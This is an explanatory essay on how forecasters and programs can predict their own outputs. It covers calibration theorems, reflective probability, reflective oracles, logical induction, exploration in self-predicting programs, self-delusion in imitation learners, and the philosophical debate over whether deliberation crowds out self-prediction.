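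### A forecaster in a contrary world

A forecaster can run into the same problem without considering a sentence about herself. In 1982, the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must expect to be well calibrated. Suppose she gives a probability of rain every morning, knowing whether it rained on each previous day, and all her forecasts come from one coherent probability distribution. Dawid's theorem applies to any endless series of days chosen using only information available before each day's weather. For example, if she says 70% on infinitely many days, she must be certain that the frequency of rain on those days will approach 70%.

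In the proof, each day's error is 1 minus her forecast if it rains and 0 minus her forecast if it doesn't. By her own probabilities, the expected error is zero whatever has happened before. By a version of the law of large numbers, she is therefore certain that her average error will approach zero.

The theorem is about what she expects, so it doesn't guarantee that she will be calibrated. In 1985, David Oakes proved that for any deterministic method of forecasting, some sequence of outcomes makes it badly calibrated. In one such sequence, it rains exactly when her forecast is below 50%. It then always rains when she says 40% and never when she says 60%, and every forecast is wrong by at least 50 points.

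The two results are compatible because, before she started, she gave this whole sequence a probability of zero. If she came to suspect what was going on, she would be in the same position each morning as she was with D.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that she can escape by randomising her forecasts. They assumed that the weather may depend on her method and her past forecasts, but not on today's random draw. Whatever the weather does, she can then become calibrated in the long run, with a probability as close to 1 as we like. Foster later published a simpler version, which works roughly as follows.

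She restricts herself to a grid of reports, such as 1%, 3%, 5% and so on, with 0% and 100% at the ends. For each report, she keeps a running total of her errors on the days she used it. The total for 0% can't be negative and the total for 100% can't be positive. If some report has a total of zero, she uses it. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring reports where the lower one has been too low and the upper one too high, and she chooses randomly between them.

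Suppose the total is +3 at 49% and −1 at 51%. She says 49% with probability 1/4 and 51% with probability 3/4, so that the two totals, weighted by these probabilities, cancel out. If it rains, she will either push the +3 further from zero or bring the −1 closer to it. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. To compare them, multiply each change by the size of the total it affects and by its probability:

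| Weather | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/4 × 3 × 0.51 = 0.3825 | 3/4 × 1 × 0.49 = 0.3675 |
| Dry | 3/4 × 1 × 0.51 = 0.3825 | 1/4 × 3 × 0.49 = 0.3675 |

In both cases the harm is only slightly larger than the benefit, so no choice of weather can make her totals grow quickly. A finer grid makes the difference smaller.

She can use this method without knowing anything about the weather, but it doesn't help with D. Whether D happens depends on the report she actually gives, so if she randomises between 49% and 51%, D will happen every time she says 49% and never when she says 51%.

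### Knowing one's own probability to within any margin

Another approach is to weaken Introspection just enough to remove the contradiction. Paul Christiano and his co-authors did this in 2013 for a probability assignment over the sentences of a mathematical language. Alfred Tarski had proved that such a language can't contain its own truth predicate, because it could then express "This sentence is not true". They asked whether a language could contain its own probability function instead.

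*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that announced the result, states their main principle. For any sentence φ and any numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

The inner P is a symbol in the language, while the outer P is the assignment itself. If the assignment gives φ a probability of 0.6, it must give probability 1 to the claim that φ's probability is between 0.59 and 0.61, and also to the claim that φ's probability is between 0.5999 and 0.6001. The claim that φ's probability is exactly 0.6 can have a probability below 1. By coherence, the assignment must give probability 0 to any range that excludes 0.6 and the values immediately around it, such as 0.7 and above.

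Let G be the sentence "My probability for G is below 0.3". If P(G) were 0.2, the assignment would give probability 1 to the claim that P(G) is between 0.1 and 0.25. That claim implies G, so P(G) would have to be 1, not 0.2. If P(G) were 0.5, the assignment would give probability 1 to the claim that P(G) is above 0.4, which implies that G is false, so P(G) would have to be 0. The same argument rules out every value except 0.3.

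The contradiction disappears if P(G) is 0.3. The assignment gives probability 1 to P(G) being above 0.2999 and below 0.3001. Within that range, it gives 30% to P(G) being slightly below 0.3 and 70% to it being 0.3 or slightly above. G is true only in the first case, so its probability is 0.3. From outside the assignment, we can see that P(G) is exactly 0.3, so G is false.

The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable assignment exists for every sentence at once. It pairs each coherent assignment A with the set of all coherent assignments that give probability 1 to the correct ranges for A's values. By the theorem, at least one assignment belongs to its own set, so it gives probability 1 to the correct ranges for its own values.

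The main loss is exact self-knowledge. The assignment gives 30% to P(G) being below 0.3, but 0% to its being below by more than a tenth, by more than a hundredth, or by more than any other fraction we can name. An ordinary number below 0.3 must be below it by some such fraction. The assignment therefore breaks a stronger rule, which Campbell-Moore calls N-additivity. Under that rule, the probability that some whole number has a property is the limit of the probabilities that one of the first n does. In the discussion below the post, one defender compares the loss to a programmer's habit of never checking whether two decimal numbers are exactly equal, but this understates it.

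The proof also gives no way to compute the assignment. (Logical inductors, the subject of the next section, can be computed and treat such sentences in a similar way.)

The principle also leaves some conditional probabilities almost unconstrained. A commenter on the post describes an agent who can take a guaranteed 5 points or a gamble that yields 10 points unless a particular sentence is true. The sentence is "My probability for this sentence is below 0.1", so its probability must be 0.1 and the gamble looks worth 9 points. But if the agent gives a probability of zero to taking the gamble, the principle allows it to think that the sentence would probably be true if it did. An agent that thinks this takes the 5 points, as it predicted. Similarly, the forecaster could have exact coherence and nearly exact self-knowledge and still have an absurd r1 for an answer she is sure she won't give.

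### An oracle that randomises at the boundary

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers computer programs that try to predict each other. One program can't always predict another by running it, because if the other does the same, neither will finish. The paper therefore gives the programs an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could. The programs can also toss coins, so their outputs may be random.

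For any program M that always finishes with a 0 or a 1, and any fraction p, a program can ask the oracle whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. A reflective oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, it says "yes".
- If the probability is less than p, it says "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, it may say either, with any chances.

The oracle makes a fresh random draw for every call, even when the question is the same.

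Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 0.5, 1 − x would be above 0.5, so the oracle would have to answer "yes" every time, which would make x equal to 1. If x were above 0.5, the oracle would have to answer "no" every time, which would make x equal to 0. Both cases are contradictory, so x must be 0.5. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, so the oracle may randomise.

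With a threshold of 0.3, the program would have to output 1 with probability 0.3, so the oracle would say "yes" 70% of the time. This matches the 70% that Christiano's assignment gives to the value being at or slightly above 0.3. His 70% is a credence about a fixed value, whereas here it is the chance that the oracle's random answer is "yes".

The existence proof uses the same kind of fixed-point theorem. One table lists the oracle's chance of saying "yes" to every question, and another lists every program's chance of outputting 1. The oracle's chances determine the programs' chances, which in turn limit what the oracle's chances can be. The theorem shows that some pair of tables meets both conditions. It wouldn't apply if the oracle always had to give a definite answer, because the oracle's chance of saying "yes" would jump from 0 to 1 as a program's chance of outputting 1 rose past p. Allowing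 any chance of "yes" at exactly p fills in the jump.

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to explain why players in a game might randomise. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Two deterministic players can't both predict each other correctly, because the one who expects to lose would switch. If both players instead use a reflective oracle to find their better option, each ends up choosing heads half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only her own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players of this kind always reach an equilibrium, and that every equilibrium arises from some reflective oracle.

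If a finite set of questions is about programs that ask the oracle only questions from that set, and only a limited number of times, one can find the oracle's chances by solving a suitable game. No ordinary computer can compute an oracle for all programs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) reports that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its guesses until they settle on the right values, but can never signal that they have settled. It also says that the assumption that all players share one oracle is hard to justify.

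That assumption matters because the rules don't always determine the answer. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then outputs 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The oracle can answer "yes" always, never or half the time and still follow the rules. Two players with different oracles could therefore make different predictions about the same program.

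The construction also gives up definite answers at the boundary, and its random answers work only because the oracle draws separately for each call. When a program does the opposite of what the oracle tells it, the answer the forecaster gets about that program doesn't affect its output. If the program acted on the same draw she received, it would output 0 whenever she got a "yes" and 1 whenever she got a "no". The editor's original question has this problem because he asked about the same "no" she would give him. She can toss a coin and correctly put her chance of saying "no" at 50%, but whichever answer she then gives him will be wrong.

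## How can a predictor with limited computing power predict itself?

A reflective oracle answers questions that no ordinary program could, but a real predictor has limited time and memory. Suppose the forecaster writes her method as a program that reads a file of polls and party statements, runs overnight and prints "yes" or "no". The file is complete and the program uses no random numbers, so its answer is already a mathematical fact, like the 87,653rd digit of π. The program can still be uncertain about that answer until it has done the calculation.

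*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two ways of being unsure what a computer will output. Someone may not know the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss she didn't see. Or she may know the program and the input but not have had time to work out the result. Thinking alone can resolve only the second kind of uncertainty, which is known as logical uncertainty.

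The program can't find out its answer in advance by running a full copy of itself. The copy would have to start by running its own copy, and so on, so none of them would ever print anything. However the simulation is designed, a run of T steps can't include a complete step-by-step run of itself, because that would take all T steps and reading the result would take at least one more. The program only has time for a shorter or rougher calculation about itself.

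Standard coherence doesn't allow for logical uncertainty. It requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the program will print "yes", this follows from its code and the file, however long the calculation. Anyone who is certain of the code and the file must therefore set q to 1 if the answer will be "yes" and to 0 if it will be "no". A predictor that sets q to 0.8 is incoherent, and a bookmaker who has already run the program can make a sure profit by betting against it.

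This demand for certainty about every provable fact is called logical omniscience. In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed applying the rule only once someone has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this doesn't specify what probabilities a reasoner should give before then.

### A market in mathematical claims

Their own proposal, logical induction, limits what the bookmaker can do. Each day, a reasoner posts prices for tickets on mathematical sentences and must buy or sell at those prices. A ticket pays $1 if its sentence is true. P_n(φ) is the price of a ticket on the sentence φ on day n, and also the reasoner's probability for φ. Meanwhile, a theorem prover gradually publishes results. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

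Traders now replace the bookmakers. A trader is a program that issues orders every day, and it must compute its orders for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. This limit rises each day, but a trader still can't use a fact that would take longer than the limit to find.

Suppose the reasoner always charges 50 cents for a ticket on "1 + 1 = 2", and the prover publishes this theorem on day 10. By day 9, a trader that buys one ticket a day has spent $4.50, and the theorems published so far don't rule out losing all of it. On day 10, it has ten tickets that cost $5 and are worth $10. It then gains another 50 cents every day, forever.

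Each day, a trader's holdings have a value under every assignment of truth and falsehood that the theorems published by then allow. The trader exploits the reasoner if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it.

A trader can see the day's prices before it trades, so prices and trades depend on each other. This would be a problem for the sentence "My price today is below 50 cents", because a trader could buy a ticket whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell one otherwise, and it would then trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require every trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader might buy one ticket at 49 cents and half a ticket at 49.5, but its order would have to reach zero at some price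 before it could start selling.

"Logical Induction" also gives an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it combines a growing list of traders, with a cap on each one's losses, into one large trader. It then searches for prices at which this large trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The gains over all days add up to no more than $1, so neither the large trader nor any trader on the list can exploit the reasoner.

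Many good properties follow from the criterion. The price of every sentence eventually settles, because a trader could profit without limit from a price that kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents. The limiting prices are coherent. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, an inductor's probability for the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proof arrives much later. If no efficient method can predict very late digits of π, the inductor's probability that such a digit is a 7 approaches 10%.

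So the forecaster's program can have a sensible q strictly between 0 and 1. If a series of such programs prints "yes" 80% of the time, with no pattern that an efficient method can find, an inductor's probability of "yes" will approach 0.8.

### What an inductor learns about its own probabilities

An inductor's prices come from a computation, so sentences about those prices are also mathematical sentences. The theorems about self-knowledge concern an infinite sequence of sentences φ_1, φ_2, …, one for each day n. An efficient program must be able to write the sentences down, but it need not be able to determine whether they are true. Below, ≈ means that the difference between two quantities approaches zero as n grows.

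The Introspection theorem concerns present probabilities. Choose limits a_n and b_n, which may depend continuously on the prices, and an efficiently computable margin δ_n that shrinks to zero. There is then an error ε_n, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

- if P_n(φ_n) is between a_n + δ_n and b_n − δ_n, then P_n("a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n") > 1 − ε_n
- if P_n(φ_n) is not between a_n − δ_n and b_n + δ_n, then P_n("a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n") < ε_n

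For example, if an inductor's probability for φ_n is 0.75 on a late enough day, the inductor also assigns a probability close to 1 to the claim that this value is between 0.7 and 0.8. The theorem doesn't cover values almost exactly at either end of the range. Christiano's probability assignment was accurate about its own values to within any margin from the start, but nobody could compute it. An inductor is computable but takes time to reach the same precision.

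A companion theorem says that

P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n("P_n(φ_n)")

where E_n is the inductor's expected value on day n. The agent who didn't know whether she had learned the result of a coin toss breaks this rule, because her credence in heads was 0.5 and she expected it to be 0.75. An inductor can't keep making that mistake day after day.

The theorem about later probabilities is called No Expected Net Update. Let f(n) be a day after n, given by a rule that is quick enough to compute. Then

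P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n("P_f(n)(φ_n)")

An inductor's current probability should therefore be close to the probability it expects to have later, much as Reflection requires. Unlike Briggs's argument for Reflection, the theorem also covers changes in probability that come only from calculating for longer.

The Self-Trust theorem is closer to Reflection itself. It uses a weight w, which is 0 if the later probability P_f(n)(φ_n) is at most p_n and 1 if it exceeds p_n by at least δ_n. In between, w rises in a straight line. If φ_n counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, then

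E_n(φ_n × w) ≥ p_n × E_n(w), up to an error that shrinks to zero

Dividing both sides by E_n(w) shows, roughly, that the present probability conditional on the later probability being above p should be at least about p. For example, an inductor may now think a conjecture is unlikely, but its probability for the conjecture, conditional on later giving it more than 95%, will still be at least about 95%.

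Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) describe this as "strong trust" in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. But the division only works if E_n(w) does not shrink to zero. If an inductor becomes sure that its later probability won't be above p, both sides of the inequality go to zero, and the theorem doesn't constrain what the inductor should think supposing that probability is above p.

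The weight slopes because trust with a sharp threshold would be wrong for some sentences. Let φ_n be the sentence "The inductor's probability for this sentence on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If that later probability is exactly 0.5, φ_n is false, so the inductor's current probability for φ_n, conditional on this, should be near 0. The current probability should be about 0.5 if the condition is only that the later one will be extremely close to 0.5, because the inductor can't predict which side of 0.5 it will fall on.

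The Paradox Resistance theorem covers the same-day version. For any fraction p between 0 and 1, let χ_n be a paradoxical sentence that is provably equivalent to "P_n(χ_n) < p". Then P_n(χ_n) approaches p as n grows. If p is 0.8, traders buy when the price is clearly below 80 cents and sell when it is clearly above. The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it is on.

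Anyone with enough computing power can later calculate the price and see whether χ_n was true. An inductor's 0.8 is therefore a large error on every such sentence, just as the forecaster's best report for D was, but no efficient trader can exploit that error in advance.

MIRI's *New paper* (2016), a summary by the research institute where the work was done, says that in the 50% case the probabilities "oscillate pseudorandomly" around one half. The theorems guarantee only that the share of true sentences so far comes arbitrarily close to one half again and again. In between, there can be very long runs of the same result, provided no efficient method can predict them, so the sentences need not come out true and false like tosses of a fair coin.

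### Programs that consult their own predictions

In a talk in 2020, Garrabrant used these results to write programs that ask an inductor about their own output. On day n, the program A_n must choose left or right. His first program does the opposite of what it predicts:

- if P_n("A_n chooses left") < 1/2, choose left
- otherwise, choose right

The inductor's probability of "left" approaches one half. If it instead rose above 0.6 again and again, a trader could wait for those days and buy tickets on "right" for less than 40 cents. The program always chooses right on such days, so every ticket would pay $1.

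If the program compares its prediction with another fraction p, the probability of left approaches p. If p is 0.3, the program goes left on about 30% of days, in the same weak sense of "about". Garrabrant suggests using this method instead of a coin toss when a program needs to act unpredictably. The program is deterministic, but an inductor with access to the code is still right to keep its probability of left near p instead of moving it to 0 or 1.

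His third program tries to win a game by comparing the probability of winning if it chooses left with the probability of winning if it chooses right, then choosing the option with the higher probability. In his example, left always wins and right wins half the time, so the program should learn to choose left.

The inductor may never correct a wrong estimate. Suppose it wrongly gives a probability of about 0 to winning if the program goes left, and gives about 0.5 to winning if the program goes right. The program goes right every day and wins half the time, as predicted. Because the program never goes left, the inductor never gets evidence that its estimate for going left is wrong.

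Traders can't correct the mistake either. Left always wins, so a trader that bought a called-off ticket on "win, given left" for 1 cent would profit if the program went left. But the program never goes left, so the trader gets its cent back every day. The inductor might give left a probability of 0.001 and "left and win" a probability of 0.00001. Both are within 0.001 of the correct value of 0, but their ratio, which is the probability of winning given left, is 0.01 when it should be 1. Garrabrant says that whether the program gets stuck depends on the inductor, so nobody can prove that it will learn to go left.

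### Forced exploration

His repair is to make the program try each option occasionally. It now follows these rules in order, where ε is a small number such as 0.01:

1. If the probability of choosing left is below ε, choose left.
2. If the probability of choosing right is below ε, choose right.
3. Otherwise, choose the option with the higher predicted chance of winning.

Under the first two rules, the program does the opposite of whatever the inductor is nearly certain it will do. If the inductor became nearly certain that the program would go right, the program would go left. The inductor therefore gets evidence about what happens after each choice, and learns that left always wins. With ε at 0.01, the program eventually goes left about 99% of the time. It loses half of the remaining 1% of games, so it wins about 99.5% overall.

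Garrabrant also describes a version that doesn't compare the two options. Outside the exploration rules, it asks "Supposing that I won, what did I do?" and chooses left with the probability it gets in reply. If x is its probability of going left, then by Bayes' rule its probability of having gone left, given that it won, is

x / (x + (1 − x)/2) = 2x/(1 + x)

At x = 0.5 this is about 0.67, and at x = 0.67 it is 0.80, so neither value is stable. Only 0 and 1 map to themselves. The exploration rules exclude 0, so this program also goes left nearly all the time.

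A program must sometimes choose the worse option to keep its beliefs accurate. A listener called this awful, and Garrabrant agreed. People often know what would happen if they did something they have never tried. A commenter on the talk points out that they know this because they assume the world follows simple rules everywhere. A predictor that doesn't assume this has to accept some failures in order to learn.

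It would be natural to reduce the cost by exploring less and less, perhaps by setting ε to 1/n on day n. Garrabrant explains that this fails, as does any other schedule that shrinks to zero and is quick to compute. The trouble can arise on a sparse set of days, such as days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Suppose that on those days one wealthy trader holds the price of "win, given left" near zero, while another holds the probability of left just above 1/n. (Garrabrant adds a third trader, which keeps the predicted value of going right slightly above zero.)

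The probability of left is then just too high to trigger exploration, so the program goes right. The first trader loses nothing, because its bets are called off. If the second trader has to buy one ticket on "left" each time, it loses a little over 10 cents, then 1 cent, then a tenth of a cent, and so on. These losses add up to only about 11 cents, so it can keep buying forever. If ε had stayed at 0.01, it would have lost a cent on each of those days and eventually run out of money.

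The program still explores on other days, but what it learns there may not correct its estimates on these days. Garrabrant says that a more complicated method does work. The program must explore infinitely often on every set of days that some fast program can pick out, while the share of all days on which it explores falls to zero.

### How much can a predictor know before it answers?

A predictor might predict its own output by treating itself as one more object in the world, such as a box on a desk that prints forecasts. It couldn't simulate the box in full, because the simulation would have to include the box simulating itself, and so on without end. It would have to use a rough model based on what the box had printed before. Because this model relies on past outputs, the predictor could use it before its current answer exists, which might otherwise seem to require seeing the future.

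A predictor's rough model of itself can still be very accurate. If the predictor has printed "30%" every morning for a year, it can expect to print "30%" tomorrow without simulating anything. If someone asks what number it will give in reply to this very question, it can say "30%" and be right, because its prediction is also its answer.

Other patterns disappear once the predictor detects them. Suppose the box's estimate for a bill has risen by 2 points a day, and it would now print 50%. It predicts that it will print 52% tomorrow. If it trusts tomorrow's estimate, it should print 52% today, but that would break the trend it used to make the forecast. If its outputs keep shifting this way, it may be unable to learn about them in any detail.

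Logical induction shows that a predictor can learn to predict itself without fully simulating itself or having a special concept of itself. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their algorithm receives only lists such as "#92305 or #19666 is true" from the theorem prover, with no labels marking which sentences are about its own prices. It learns about itself much as it learns about other programs, except that its traders can see the day's prices. This is possible because the algorithm finds prices and trades that fit together instead of fixing one before the other.

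How well the inductor can predict a program's output depends on how the output responds to the prediction. If the program ignores the prediction, the inductor can learn any pattern in the output that an efficient trader could find. If the program does the opposite of what the inductor predicts, the inductor can do no better than 50%, even with the program's complete code.

### What can go wrong on any particular day

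All these guarantees hold only in the long run. An inductor could post absurd prices for its first million days and still meet the criterion, because any one trader could gain only a limited amount in that time. The total-probability rule is also a long-run guarantee. The theorems allow an inductor's p to be 13.5 cents away from the value implied by its other prices on one Monday. If that gap persisted, a trader could collect 13.5 cents every day without limit, which the criterion rules out.

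There is also no general way to compute when the prices become reliable. Suppose a program could take any provable sentence and any margin, and name a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1. One could then find out whether an arbitrary sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching its price. If the sentence is provable, the search will find a proof. If it isn't, its price will settle below $1 and, for some margin, be outside that margin after the named day. But no program can decide in general whether a sentence is provable, so no program can name these days for every provable sentence. A program might be able to do so for a narrower class of questions, such as what one particular program will print, but the theorems don't provide one.

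Before logical induction, abramdemski (2015) reported in *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification* on a group's search for a condition that would apply at every finite time. The group considered a method that starts with rough probabilities for mathematical sentences and refines them. They wanted all the sentences with current probabilities between 0.6 and 0.7, for example, to have final probabilities whose average is also in that range. They convinced themselves that this was very likely impossible, but didn't find a proof.

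He also describes an easy way to meet the condition, which he calls a "cheater's solution". The reasoner treats the discovery of a contradiction as a random event and assigns it a probability. The reasoner then considers its estimates as likely to drift up as down. But contradictions aren't random, so an outsider might still be able to predict which way the estimates will move.

The theorems are also of little use for a question that comes up only once. The editor wants to know what answer the forecaster's program will give about this bill, and an inductor may not yet have learned how its probabilities for such questions relate to the program's answers. Running the algorithm for longer is not a realistic remedy, since Garrabrant and colleagues describe its running time as "abysmal" and don't intend the algorithm for practical use.

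## Is a predictor's own answer evidence or an act?

The forecaster's program works out its answer from a file of polls, so she can learn something about the bill from its "yes". But a program that imitates a better-informed person may answer "yes" for reasons unrelated to the event.

Suppose two party leaders are as likely as not to have made a secret deal, and a party insider knows whether they did. When a newspaper asks her if there is a deal, she says "yes" with probability 0.9 if there is one and 0.1 if there isn't. The newspaper has a program that learned these probabilities from her past interviews but has no information about this deal.

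If the program hears the insider say "yes", its credence in a deal should rise to 0.9. Out of 100 cases, 50 would end in a deal, and she would say "yes" in 45 of those. She would also say "yes" in 5 of the 50 cases without a deal, so 45 of her 50 "yes" answers would be true.

Now the newspaper asks the program to answer in her place. The program assigns equal probability to her saying "yes" and "no", so it picks one at random and says "yes". If it then treats this "yes" as her answer, its credence in a deal rises to 0.9. The credence should stay at 0.5, because the random draw would have come out the same with or without a deal.

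The jump to 0.9 comes from conditioning on the answer, which means treating it as a sign of whatever usually causes it. An intervention treats the answer as set from outside, so that it can have effects but carries no evidence about its causes. In the usual notation,

P(deal given "yes") = 0.9, but P(deal given do("yes")) = 0.5

The total-probability rule can't reveal the mistake, because the program is equally likely to draw "yes" or "no" and its credence moves to 0.9 or 0.1 accordingly, so the average is still 0.5. But over many such questions, there would be a deal in only half the cases where the program gave 0.9, so comparing its credences with outcomes would reveal the mistake. Its average Brier penalty would be 0.41, compared with 0.25 if it had stayed at 0.5.

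The error also grows with repetition. After one "yes", the program gives a probability of 0.82 to the insider saying "yes" again, so it will probably draw another "yes". Two "yes" answers raise its probability of a deal to almost 0.99.

### Delusions in programs that imitate experts

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call such errors self-delusions. In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so anyone who sees the expert open a box can be sure of a prize. A program that imitates the expert but lacks this knowledge has to pick a box at random. If it conditions on its own pick, it becomes certain of a prize, whichever box it picked. If it treats the pick as an intervention, it gives the prize a probability of one half.

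The prize's position is a confounder, a hidden cause of both the expert's choice and what the expert finds. If the program can see the prize before it picks, conditioning and intervening give the same result. The results are also the same if the causal order is reversed and someone puts the prize in whichever box the program picks. A predictor therefore needs to know what causes what before it can tell how to treat its own output.

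Ortega and colleagues also simulated five slot machines. One paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picked the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A program imitated the expert for 20 rounds without knowing which machine was best. When it conditioned on its own picks, it mostly played a wrong machine in two of three runs. In one of these, it chose the same bad machine 19 times and won only five rounds. When it treated its picks as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

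Six short runs are weak evidence, but the arithmetic explains the result. The expert is six times as likely to pick a machine when that machine is best as when a particular rival is best. So each time the program picks a machine, conditioning on that pick multiplies the odds in favour of the machine by 6. Losing the round divides those odds by only 3, so the program's odds on a machine double every time it picks that machine and loses.

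A language model has a similar problem because it predicts its next words partly from its own earlier ones. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer replies that the menu has tacos instead, and the chatbot agrees, but when the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers. If a model gives its own sentence the same weight as one from an employee who has seen the menu, it treats a random choice of words as fact for the rest of the conversation. The effect is small if other text already settles the matter, such as a menu the customer has pasted in.

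Their remedy is to let the program make its own pick during training and then have the expert reveal what he would have picked. The penalty depends on the probability the program gave the expert's pick, but the game continues from the program's own pick. The program can then learn to continue from its own picks without treating them as the expert's. Recordings of experts aren't enough for this, because they don't show what an expert would have done after the program chose differently.

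### When one's own answer is evidence

Ortega and colleagues conclude that one can learn only from the effects of one's actions, not from the actions themselves. Reflection seems to conflict with this, because it requires the forecaster to defer on Monday to the credence she will have on Tuesday.

The conflict disappears once we ask what produces the answer. A "yes" is evidence of a deal to the extent that this speaker was more likely to say it with a deal than without one:

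| Who says "yes" | Chance if there is a deal | Chance if there isn't | Probability of a deal after the "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insider | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A program that has read a fairly reliable leak | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| A program that samples blindly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The deluded program draws its answer blindly but uses the insider's chances for it. Conditioning would have done no harm if the program had conditioned on the fact that it said "yes" because of a random draw.

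A later report is therefore evidence when it comes from new information or further calculation, but not when it differs from the earlier one only because of sampling noise. The forecaster's Tuesday answer is informative because of the headcount, and it would also be informative if her program had spent the night calculating.

Many answers are partly evidence and partly act. On Monday, when the forecaster planned to sample her answer from a Tuesday credence of 0.6 or 0.9, a "yes" was evidence because it suggested the higher credence. Once she knows on Tuesday that her credence is 0.6, a randomly drawn "yes" should not change it.

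A forecaster who doesn't know her own credence, however, may learn something about it from her "yes", just as the agent in the coin example could learn from the price she posted. So treating every output as an intervention would be too strict for a predictor that has lost track of its earlier information. If a language model works out 17 × 24 in steps and writes "408", it can safely use that figure later, because a calculation produced it. But a customer's name that the model invented is no evidence of what the customer is called, even though both the name and the figure appear in the text only as words the model wrote earlier.

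### Can someone predict a choice while making it?

A forecaster may also choose what to say, perhaps to please the editor or protect her reputation. Choosing an answer is different from predicting it. In an example from *Prediction and Decision* (2026), neuroscientists implant a chip in your brain and tell you that it will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will walk, but you haven't decided to. If you had decided to walk, you would also believe that you will, but you would base that belief on your reasons for walking instead of on evidence.

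The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that a person shouldn't assign probabilities to the options she is choosing between. In Levi's phrase, "deliberation crowds out prediction". His ban covers only the choice she is making now, so on Monday a forecaster may still assign a probability to the answer she will give on Tuesday. People need such forecasts to manage their own behavior. In an example from White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, someone who expects to say something cruel to her mother on the phone may have a good reason not to call.

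One argument for the ban is that these probabilities have no use. White points out that if you are wondering whether to get up, thinking that you will probably stay in bed gives you no reason to stay or to get up. You choose the option you prefer, however likely you were to choose it.

Spohn also argued that bets can't measure such probabilities, because a bet on your own act changes your incentive to perform it. Suppose the forecaster will say "no" unless she can make more than $4 by saying "yes". A bookmaker offers her a $10 ticket that pays $15 if she says "yes". She can buy it, say "yes" and make $5, so she does. If he instead offers a $4 ticket that pays $6, she can make only $2, so she refuses. Rabinowicz gives these prices in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, where he reconstructs the argument in order to criticise it. Both tickets cost two thirds of what they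 pay, so they should be equally good value to someone with a fixed probability of saying "yes". Her decisions depend instead on whether the profit is large enough to change her answer, so they don't measure her probability of giving it.

In Levi's argument, a predictor who prefers to say "no" can say it and also buy a ticket that pays $1 if she does. She controls the answer, so even at a price of $1 she loses nothing. If her betting price is her probability, she must be certain that she will say "no". But Levi also holds that an option isn't open to someone who is certain she won't take it, so "yes" would not be open to her. The same would be true of every inferior option a rational person faces, so the rules of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi stresses that the argument assumes credences are betting prices. He allows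 that a person could have some other kind of credence about her options, but thinks it would be useless to her.

The ban also affects ordinary forecasts. The editor could calculate q as (p − r0)/(r1 − r0), and Rabinowicz uses the same formula for a choice and any event that depends on it. So if the forecaster can't have a q while she is choosing her answer, she can't have a p for the bill either, unless r1 and r0 are equal. They are equal if she treats her answer as a free act with no influence on the bill, because choosing to say "yes" then gives her no evidence about whether it will pass. But if her answer might sway some votes, she can't have a probability for the bill until she has decided.

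Alan Hájek argues in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that such gaps would be everywhere, since people deliberate all the time. They would threaten the rule of updating by conditionalization and the definition of conditional probability as a ratio, which needs a probability for the condition. Supporters of the ban can reply that conditional probability doesn't need that definition. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) points out that Frank Ramsey thought in the 1920s that someone could have a degree of belief in q given p without having one in p.

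Rabinowicz instead concludes from the betting arguments that if offering a bet changes how likely an act is, betting is a bad way to measure the probability, but the probability may still exist. He also questions Levi's inference that someone willing to both perform an act and bet on it is willing to make the bet alone. A motorist may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he has any doubt about whether he will change lanes. Similarly, the forecaster may be willing to say "no" and buy a ticket on it, but unwilling to pay $1 for the ticket if she isn't sure what she will say. Levi replies that someone with such doubts isn't treating her answer as under her control, and so isn't deliberating about it.

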